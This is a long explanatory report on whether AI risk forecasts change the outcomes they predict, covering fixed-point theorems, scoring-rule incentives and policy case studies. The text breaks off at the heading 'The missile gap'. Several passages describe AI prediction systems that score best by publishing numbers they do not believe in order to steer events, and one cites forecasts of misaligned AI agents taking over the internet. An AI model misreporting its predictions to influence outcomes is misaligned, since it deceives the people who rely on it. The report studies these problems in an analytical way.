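# Can AI risk forecasters stay neutral when their forecasts shape policy?

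## How can a forecast about AI change what it forecasts?

AI forecasters mainly produce timelines and risk estimates. A timeline forecasts when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually with a probability for each year. A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, often called P(doom). Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ, and the forecast date depends heavily on which one is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt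 the machines, was 2116.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes a prediction that AGI is likely within three years. Investors who believe it have a reason to fund data centres now. A government that fears a rival state will build AGI first has a reason to subsidise its own laboratories, and a laboratory that fears coming second may cut its testing short. If enough readers react in these ways, AGI arrives sooner than it would have without the forecast.

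A forecast that AGI will arrive within three years can also be self-defeating, meaning that publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Alarmed legislators might limit the training of new models, or laboratories might agree to slow down, so that three years later there is no AGI. Different readers may react in opposite ways at the same time, so the net effect could be large, small or nil. Sceptics who predict that AGI is at least thirty years away face the problem too, since pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or induce complacency, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

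The standard technological example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's Law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry built its planning roadmaps around that rate. Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with that rate. Nobody can say how much of the doubling would have happened without the roadmaps.

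Amodei (2026) made a forecast that he plainly hoped would be self-defeating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He offered this as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. Two months later, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. The episode shows how such a forecast is meant to work, but it is poor evidence of how well it works, because Amodei also ran the company that slowed down.

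### Where the idea comes from

The worry that a forecast can change what it forecasts predates AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in a book that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers* that Morgenstern believed any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who each try to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. He thought the problem got worse with more than two players.

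Morgenstern's argument depends on the forecast being published. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the distinction economists later drew between a private prediction, which cannot alter events, and a public one, which can. A private prediction is like a weather forecast in this respect. Performative prediction is now the technical term for prediction in which the published forecast affects the outcome. Morgenstern's description of the problem has lasted, but his conclusion was too strong, because economists showed in 1954 that a public forecast can in principle allow for its own effect and still come true.

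Unlike Morgenstern, who saw forecasts destroying themselves, the sociologist Robert Merton was interested in forecasts that come true because people believe them. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. In a second example, closer to the subject of this report, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring on the war. He mentioned the opposite case, which he called "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Other names followed, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect", which the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*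 (2009) lists as a later rediscovery of the concept.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at the start and becomes true only because people act on it. That definition is too strict for AI forecasts, because nobody can establish whether "AGI is likely within three years" was false on the day it appeared. It is more useful to ask whether publishing the forecast made AGI within three years more or less likely. Merton's warning that the prophet will cite the course of events "as proof that he was right from the very beginning" still applies. If AGI does arrive within the three years, its arrival alone will not show whether the forecaster foresaw it or helped bring it about by attracting funding.

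### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast gives the overall probability of an outcome without showing what the forecaster assumes people will do. A conditional forecast gives the probability if a particular policy or event occurs. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI within three years at 60% without a deliberate slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The unconditional forecast is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. If that forecast alarms enough governments to raise the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the unconditional figure falls to 40%, while the two conditional figures stay the same.

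That makes conditional forecasts more robust, but only to reactions the condition covers. If publication also attracts investment, the 60% estimate will rise, because "no deliberate slowdown" doesn't limit how much investors spend.

Two posts from late 2026 show how a forecast that assumes no slowdown can be adjusted to allow for one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A month later Oscar, a writer on the forum LessWrong, removed that assumption in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. (TED-AI, or "top-expert-dominating AI", is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.) He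 took a panel's forecasts of how long deliberate slowing might delay such systems, which averaged about eight months, and added them to the group's dates. This made the median date seven to nine months later.

Oscar's calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is progressing fast or slowly. He doubts this, because he expects longer timelines to give governments more time to legislate. He also warns that the same calculation could mislead when applied to risk. Governments are more likely to impose a slowdown after an alarming accident, and such accidents are more likely in worlds where AI is dangerous, so worlds without a slowdown will tend to be somewhat safer than average. The risk if a slowdown happens therefore differs from the risk if we chose one, and a reader who wants policy advice usually needs the latter.

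Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions for a related reason. They note that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening tells us little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) goes further and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose. If he is right, every unconditional risk estimate includes a forecast of how people will act, whether or not the forecaster states it.

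### Who makes the forecasts and who reads them

Survey teams question AI researchers, sometimes thousands at a time. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from volunteers and score them once the answer is known. Other projects recruit superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Scenario writers such as the AI Futures Project describe a possible future in detail and attach dates to it. Evaluators test existing models, and readers extend the trend in the results. The best-known evaluator is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit of about 30 people. Its chart tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs.

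Leaders of AI laboratories make forecasts too, and theirs can double as plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was an "internal goal" of the company, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He added that the company might "totally fail" at it. Unlike an outsider who predicts the same date, Altman can assign staff to the goal.

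Readers of AI forecasts include government officials, investors, research funders and AI laboratories, and a forecast's effect depends on which of them act on it. Sarma and colleagues observe that two readers can accept the same forecast and act differently, because a venture capitalist and an official, for example, may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

In practice, the people who make AI forecasts are hard to separate from the people who read them. The AI Futures Project works one floor above METR, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. METR takes no money from the major AI companies but receives free computing credits from them. When Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines in November 2026, their biggest single source was a METR report on how fast Anthropic was progressing, and they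 based a demand to companies like Anthropic on it. None of this is improper, but it means that several forecasts that agree may rest on the same few observations. Sarma and colleagues warn of correlated errors among forecasters and laboratories that share social networks and incentives.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who ask whether a forecaster is neutral may be asking whether the forecaster reports what he or she believes, recommends no policy, or avoids choosing or adjusting a forecast for its effect on readers. A forecaster can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

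Forecasters commonly advocate policies alongside their forecasts, and they can do so honestly. In the same post as their dates, Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and nothing in the post suggests that they do not believe the dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause.

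Suppose an analyst privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% but publishes 30% because she wants ministers to act. She has misreported her belief to influence them, although a careless reader would think her the more neutral of the two because she recommends no policy.

Selective reporting is harder to spot. A third forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035. He puts only the 2028 figure in his headline, because it will frighten people. He believes the number and recommends no policy, but he chose it for its effect. A colleague who withholds the 2028 figure for fear of starting a race is also choosing what to report for its effect.

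A forecast can be neutral in any of the three senses and still have an effect, and no forecaster with an audience could promise to have none. METR's researchers told the New York Times that they were not rooting for any particular outcome, but OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the best score on METR's chart, The Star reports. When Sarma and colleagues write that AGI forecasts are "not neutral observations of an external reality", they mean this kind of effect and are not criticizing anyone's honesty.

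### Why AI is a hard case

Economic forecasts can also change what they forecast, but millions of households and firms each react only slightly to a forecast of recession, and economists have decades of data showing roughly how. The pace of frontier AI depends on a handful of companies and a few governments, too few for their reactions to average out. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He thought one company's six-week delay was "very substantial" in such a race. An AI forecaster therefore has to guess what particular people will do after reading the forecast, which is close to Morgenstern's original Holmes and Moriarty problem.

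These people read the forecasts and respond to them. The day after Amodei's November essay, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a domestic slowdown would not be enough and that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China.

Forecasters are also weakest at predicting how people and institutions will react, which is how a forecast changes its own outcome. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, had held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. One scenario is thin evidence. Still, whether a forecast such as "AGI is likely within three years" fulfils or defeats itself depends largely on politics and money, and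 a good record of forecasting model capabilities is little help in predicting those.

AI risk forecasts are hard to check against outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can compare that figure with what happened on hundreds of such days. AGI arrives at most once, and Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that no forecast of its arrival had yet resolved. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and survival is only weak evidence about which forecaster was right. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 20%, they give survival chances of 99% and 80%, so survival favours the first by a ratio of only about 1.24 to 1. If the 20% warning made governments more careful, even that small advantage disappears, because 20% may have been the right figure for a world without the warning. Outcomes will therefore rarely reveal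 whether a forecaster has shaded a risk estimate up or down.

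## Can a forecast that changes its own outcome still be accurate?

In principle, a forecast that changes its own outcome can usually still be accurate. A forecaster who knows how readers will react can look for a number that will be right after they react. But finding that number is harder than proving it exists, and a forecaster who wants a good accuracy score will often do better by publishing a different number.

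### The 1954 theorem

Let p be the published probability of some event, such as AGI within three years, and let the response function R(p) be the event's probability once people have read the forecast and responded. If R(30%) is 20%, a published forecast of 30% is ten percentage points too high. A forecast is still accurate after publication when R(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point.

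Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, looked for fixed points in forecasts of market prices. In the same year, Herbert Simon looked for them in election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both found that at least one fixed point exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome's probability jump.

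For a single probability, the proof uses the gap R(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap equals R(0), which cannot be negative because it is a probability. At p = 1 it equals R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If R is continuous, the gap is too, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive, and there R(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give Simon's version, in which a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil is never lifted and stays inside the square. A timeline with a probability for each year needs a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the conclusion is the same.

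When a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a government will ban large training runs as soon as an official panel puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and suppose the risk is 15% without the ban and 2% with it. If the panel publishes 10% or less, the risk is 15%, and if it publishes anything higher, the risk is 2%, so no figure is accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for Covid-19, where a forecast of many cases triggers the social distancing that prevents them.

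Real governments are less mechanical than this. If the panel is unsure where the threshold lies, then from its point of view the chance of a ban rises gradually with the published figure, and a fixed point exists again. How often the trap occurs in practice is less clear. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) argues that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct forecast. But *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that even well-behaved model economies may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

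### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

Forecasting tournaments rely on proper scoring rules, under which honest reporting gives the best expected score provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so it is a loss. The event happens with probability R(p) and then costs the forecaster (1 − p)². Otherwise it costs p². The expected loss is therefore

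L(p) = R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = p² + R(p)(1 − 2p).

The same quantity splits into two parts, as Boeken and colleagues point out:

L(p) = (p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

The squared term is the forecaster's error. The remainder measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. A weather forecaster can reduce only the error, but a forecaster whose forecast changes R(p) can also make the event more predictable. She may score better by doing so, even if her error grows.

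Take a self-defeating case in which warnings of an AI catastrophe lead governments to take precautions. Let R(p) = 0.4 − 0.5p, with R(p) equal to zero for any forecast above 80%. Every ten points added to the forecast cut the true probability by five. The fixed point solves p = 0.4 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4/1.5, or 26.7%. The expected loss is

L(p) = p² + (0.4 − 0.5p)(1 − 2p) = 2p² − 1.3p + 0.4.

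The expected loss has slope 4p − 1.3, which is zero at p = 32.5%, so that forecast minimizes it. The true probability is then 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.325, or 23.75%. The forecaster has overstated the danger by almost nine points, yet her expected loss is 0.189, lower than the 0.196 she would expect from the honest forecast of 26.7%. This is because her higher forecast makes the catastrophe less likely, and so easier to predict.

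Now suppose that alarming forecasts feed the danger, perhaps because they persuade rival laboratories to race. Let R(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. The fixed point solves p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives 25%. The expected loss is

L(p) = p² + (0.1 + 0.6p)(1 − 2p) = −0.2p² + 0.4p + 0.1.

Her expected loss increases with p over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the forecaster scores best by reporting a 0% chance of catastrophe, even though the true probability is then 10%. That report lowers her expected loss from 0.188 to 0.100.

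The same scoring rule rewards alarm in one example and reassurance in the other. Close to a fixed point, the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability is negligible, so the forecaster's score improves if changing the forecast pushes the true probability away from 50%. In both examples, shading the forecast also makes the catastrophe less likely, but only because it was unlikely to begin with. If the fixed point were 80%, the forecaster would improve her score by making the catastrophe even more likely.

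These cases are not rare. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem with AI systems built only to make predictions in mind. Its main theorem concerns strictly proper scoring rules, under which honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no effect. If a smooth response function R is picked at random, then under mild conditions the probability is zero that the best-scoring report is also a fixed point, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the exceptions occur when the fixed point happens to be exactly 50% or R happens to be flat at that point.

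A forecaster can therefore fail to be neutral even if she has no view on AI policy. If she cares only about her score and knows how her readers will react, she has a reason to publish a number she doesn't believe, chosen for its effect.

### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error, the gap between the best-scoring report and the probability that results from it. In general, the bound is the steepness of R times a factor that depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, the error is at most the slope of R (ignoring its sign) times the report's distance from 50%. In the self-defeating example, this bound is 0.5 × 17.5 = 8.75 points, which equals the forecaster's error.

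No report can be more than 50 points from 50%, so the error never exceeds half the slope. If a ten-point rise in the forecast moves the true probability by one point, the error is at most five points. That is tolerable when the probability is near 50%, but not when the risk is small. Suppose a catastrophe has a fixed point of 2% and a slope of one tenth in either direction. If publication reduces the risk, so that R(p) = 0.022 − 0.1p, the best-scoring report is 6%. If publication increases it, so that R(p) = 0.018 + 0.1p, the best-scoring report is zero. Many disagreements over extinction risk are about numbers of this size.

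The report can also be far from the fixed point even when it is close to the probabilities that result from it. Oesterheld and colleagues give a separate bound on that distance, which grows without limit as the slope approaches one, where the outcome moves point for point with the forecast. They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear response functions. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Random functions don't show how real audiences behave, but the results suggest that sizeable errors don't require a contrived example.

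### When several forecasts are honest

The 1954 theorem promises at least one fixed point, and there may be more. Oesterheld and colleagues return to Merton's bank. A newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and its readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three are fixed points. If the newspaper prints any of them, it will still believe the figure after its readers react.

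Suppose the newspaper makes a small error and corrects it by repeatedly printing the probability that its last forecast produced. If it starts at 55%, the true probability is 53.8%. Printing 53.8% lowers the probability again, and the forecasts fall towards 10%. If it starts at 65%, the true probability is 66.0%, and the forecasts rise towards 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are stable, because the newspaper returns to them after a small error, while 60% is unstable. Stability depends on the slope of R, which is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so each correction there shrinks the error. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so each correction enlarges it.

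The newspaper can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone. The bank will probably survive if the paper prints a 10% chance of failure and probably fail if it prints 90%, so either forecast would be exactly right. By choosing one, the newspaper also influences whether the bank survives. An editor who refuses to pick a forecast for its effect could start with what readers already expect and correct the forecast repeatedly until it settles at the nearest stable point. Oesterheld and colleagues favour procedures of this kind for AI systems because the system doesn't then choose the stable point to serve a goal. The forecast still affects the bank, however, and later data won't reveal that influence, because at a stable point the data never contradict the forecast that helped produce them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers.

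Scoring the newspaper's forecasts makes the problem worse. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.09, although the 90% forecast probably ruins the bank. If the newspaper may print any figure, it scores best by printing 100%, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

AI timelines could have the same structure if investors and laboratories move mainly because they expect others to move. The economist Alfonso Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits" (*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, 2023). A laboratory that races because it expects its rivals to race is a tracker. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.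 Everyone acts on the expectation the forecast gives them, so the forecaster needs credibility more than foresight. However, the model assumes a very large number of people who each have a negligible effect, and there are only a handful of frontier AI laboratories.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential scoring rule can in theory bring the error as close to zero as the scorer likes, provided the scorer knows a limit on the slope of R. But the stakes become very uneven. The forecaster might gain or lose millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and only a few cents near 50%, and they prove that every rule that achieves the same precision has this defect. If there are several fixed points, the rule also gives the forecaster a preference among them.

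The solution does not work with three or more outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain minimum, which grows with the forecaster's influence. This limit applies to AGI timelines that give a probability for each year, but not to yes-or-no questions such as "Will AGI arrive by 2030?"

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead adds an audit, which is more likely to catch the forecaster the further her report is from the true probability. Adding an audit to a proper scoring rule reduces the incentive to misreport but never eliminates it. In the self-fulfilling example above, the honest answer is 25% and the best-scoring one is 0%. If the expected penalty is 1.7 times the square of the misreport, the best report rises to 15%. With a multiplier of 3.2, it reaches 20%. The best report approaches 25% as the penalty grows but never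 reaches it.

Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score, paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audit. The forecaster then gains nothing by moving the outcome, and her only concern is not getting caught misreporting. Chan concedes that the audit requires some knowledge of the true probability, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so an auditor could not check a 10% estimate against it. An auditor could compare the estimate with the forecaster's private notes, which would reveal a deliberate misstatement but not a careless or wishful estimate. Flat pay also gives the forecaster no reason to work hard at getting the number right.

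Chan's scheme rewards forecasters for reporting the probability before publication, which is not always a fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains correct once published. In one of his two models, extreme forecasts pull the true probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the probability is 10% beforehand and the forecaster honestly reports 10%, the true probability becomes 35.6%, so her forecast is badly wrong.

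Another possible solution is to make forecasters compete. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, scores two or more forecasters against each other, so that each one's gain is the others' loss. Making the event more predictable helps them all equally, so none of them gains an advantage by doing it. Hudson applies this to forecasts conditional on a decision-maker's options, which have their own incentive problems. His proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but AI risk forecasters disagree enormously about them.

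### Calibrated forecasts can be useless

Scoring rules are designed to get a forecaster who already knows the truth to report it. A forecaster who doesn't know R has to learn it. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, whatever the response function, even one with jumps. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that, for example, the event happens on about 30% of the occasions when the forecaster says 30%.

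The forecaster works by trial and error, publishing a forecast, observing the outcome, adjusting and repeating. An existing learning algorithm guarantees that the errors average out even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and readers who react to a forecast are no harder to handle than such an opponent. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of its past forecasting rules at random and uses it. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

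A forecaster can get round the jumps by randomising. Perdomo gives the example of an event whose true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts, so no single forecast is right. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and slightly over 50%, the event will happen half the time, as predicted.

The same example shows that calibration may be of little use. The forecaster says roughly 50% every time, so her forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Her expected Brier loss is about 0.25, the worst possible in this world. If she had said 0%, the true probability would have been 1% and her expected loss 0.01. Saying 100% would have given her the same expected loss, but the event would have been almost certain to happen.

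Perdomo takes this to mean that a good forecaster in such a setting has to steer events as well as predict them. His example is extreme, because the outcome follows the forecast almost point for point, but the problem is general. If the event is a catastrophe, publishing a forecast of 0% is very different from publishing one of 100%, yet both get the same score. To steer events, a forecaster needs a view about which outcome to aim for, and a neutral forecaster is supposed to leave that view out.

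### What AI forecasters don't have

Most of these results assume that somebody knows R, and Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster does. In the 1954 theorem, the forecaster needs R to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera stresses how demanding this is, because R depends on how far readers believe the forecast, and each degree of belief has its own fixed point. He concludes that forecasters may never discover the correct forecast even where one exists. For AI, even the direction in which a forecast would shift the outcome is uncertain.

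A forecaster gains little by trying to influence her readers if she can't tell which way they will react. If she is unsure of R, she can average over the possibilities, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. Suppose she thinks the self-defeating and self-fulfilling examples above are equally likely. The average response function is then 0.25 + 0.05p, which is nearly flat. Its fixed point is 26.3% and the best-scoring report is 25%, so she has almost no reason to shade her forecast. Her uncertainty protects her honesty more than her accuracy. The forecast of 26.3% does well in both cases only because their fixed points, 26.7% and 25%, happen to be close together. If they had been 5% and 60%, no single forecast would have been nearly right in both.

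R may also change while she is trying to learn it. Readers who have heard "AGI within three years" before may ignore it the second time, or panic if a new AI model has just frightened them. The standard models don't account for this because they assume that the same forecast always produces the same response.

The main problem for AI forecasters is the lack of repeated trials. Perdomo's method needs many rounds. Boeken and colleagues propose another fix, in which the scorer estimates how unpredictable the event was and subtracts that from the loss, so that the forecaster is penalised only for her error. Their estimate needs at least two outcomes for the same forecast under the same conditions. A bank regulator might collect those, but AGI can arrive only once. Forecasters can practise on questions that resolve within months, such as next year's benchmark scores, but they would learn little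 about R because hardly anyone changes policy over a benchmark forecast.

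## Have AI forecasts drawn in money and sped up the race?

Nobody has measured how investors, governments and laboratories respond to AI forecasts, so the evidence that forecasts have sped up AI consists of individual cases. It is easy to find people citing a forecast to raise capital, to justify national competition or to argue that a laboratory must not fall behind, but much harder to find a decision that the forecast changed.

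### Raising capital

Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic AGI forecasts drive funding and attract talent, but the example they develop is Moore's Law, not AI. They also rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals about timelines, because it reflects bets by informed people with money at stake. But if forecasts help attract that investment, it is not independent evidence for them.

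AI companies present forecasts to investors. In a pitch deck that the news site TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor who believed this had about two years to invest in one of those companies. Anthropic has since raised far more than the $5 billion it was then seeking, but we can't tell from the deck alone whether people invested because of the prediction or the products.

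The most specific story of a forecaster influencing investors concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the approach of AGI, in June 2024. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, many investors sold their AI shares. Fortune (2025) reports that a major technology fund kept its shares after an analyst said "Leopold says it's fine". The story is second-hand and appears alongside the recollections of a man who had invested in Aschenbrenner's own AI fund. Also, keeping shares supports their price but gives AI companies no new money.

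Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He argues that the companies raise money by persuading people that AGI is imminent, and that a vivid story from outsiders distracts from the flaws in the companies' own case. In his view, this gives more power to the companies that are racing hardest.

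A story in which AI kills everyone can still attract investors through its claim that AI will soon be able to do almost any job. An investor who believes that claim has a reason to buy a share of the profits, and the extinction ending need not put him off, since no other investment would pay out in that case either. Marcus's charge is about the scenario's effect, so it could be true even if the writers wanted the opposite.

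Marcus's evidence is much weaker than his reasoning. He names no investor who cited *AI 2027*, and the largest investments were already under way when it appeared. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round on 31 March 2025, three days before the scenario came out. When its authors later postponed their dates, Marcus took this as proof that the United States had been rebuilding its economy "around a myth". That was premature, because the same group brought its dates forward again in November 2026. Companies clearly use forecasts to raise money, but nobody has shown how much less they would have raised without them.

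### Justifying national competition

*Situational Awareness* gave American officials a complete argument for racing China to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner extended the trends in AI performance and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence to follow. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that China could compete by building data centres and stealing algorithms. He therefore expected, and wanted, the US government to take over the leading laboratories. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that the case for a takeover depends on rapid progress, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. Winning the race would not protect the United States if it could not control the AI it built.

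The essay reached powerful readers. Policymakers and national security officials passed it around, according to Fortune, and Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, thought "some general or national security person" would read it and decide to act on it. Kasten, a writer on AI policy, sees the essay's "fingerprints" on statements by the incoming Trump administration.

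One forecaster's influence is hard to identify when many people hold the same views. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had written up what was already common wisdom inside the laboratories, so an official could have heard it from any of their executives. Officials could also find a second opinion. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published within two months on a website that national security lawyers read, questioned the assumptions behind his 2027 date.

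Washington's next steps only partly matched Aschenbrenner's essay. The government did not take over the laboratories, and Dubach points to commercial deals and looser export controls that run against the security clampdown Aschenbrenner expected. Officials kept the part about beating China but left out most of what would have restricted American companies, as one would expect if they were using the essay to support a policy they already liked. Aaronson feared this would happen. He told Fortune that even if Aschenbrenner did not believe in accelerating at all costs, "his essay will be used by people who do".

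Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The leading recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal included multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and a top-priority rating for AI supplies in defence procurement. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

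No public evidence links Aschenbrenner to the commission's recommendation, although the timing is suggestive. The commission attached no date or forecast to the recommendation, and in a report of nearly 800 pages it mentioned AGI only where it proposed the programme. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea to his colleagues, argued that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning (Axios, 2025). He also said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which is a loose forecast. But his argument doesn't depend on a date, so a commissioner who expected AGI in 2045 could have accepted it.

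In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. On that basis, it asked for tighter export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. The forecast may have added urgency, but it did not set the goal, because President Trump had already signed an order in January making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

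### What Vance said about *AI 2027*

Commentators often cite Vice-President JD Vance as proof that *AI 2027* reached the White House. The evidence is a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, in which Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance did not name the scenario, but Douthat's guest a few days earlier, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), was Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, though the Irish Examiner was right to write only that he "appeared to reference" it.

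Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race Vance had already described. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance already held his views on China and regulation when he came to *AI 2027*. This counts against the conclusion, drawn by some readers, that a scenario meant as a warning about losing control of AI taught the vice-president to race. When he was a vice-presidential candidate, the newsletter ChinaTalk described him as treating factories, chips and weapons as parts of one national security problem. In February 2025, seven weeks before *AI 2027* appeared, he told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention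 of the steam engine'*). Other readers find it encouraging that he did not dismiss a pause outright. The scenario may have introduced him to the idea of a pause, but the interview doesn't establish that.

Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo's group moved its dates back, which is another sign that the White House was paying attention. Krishnan felt misled, so he had presumably taken the original date seriously, but we can't tell from his anger which policy, if any, he had based on it.

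### The missile gap

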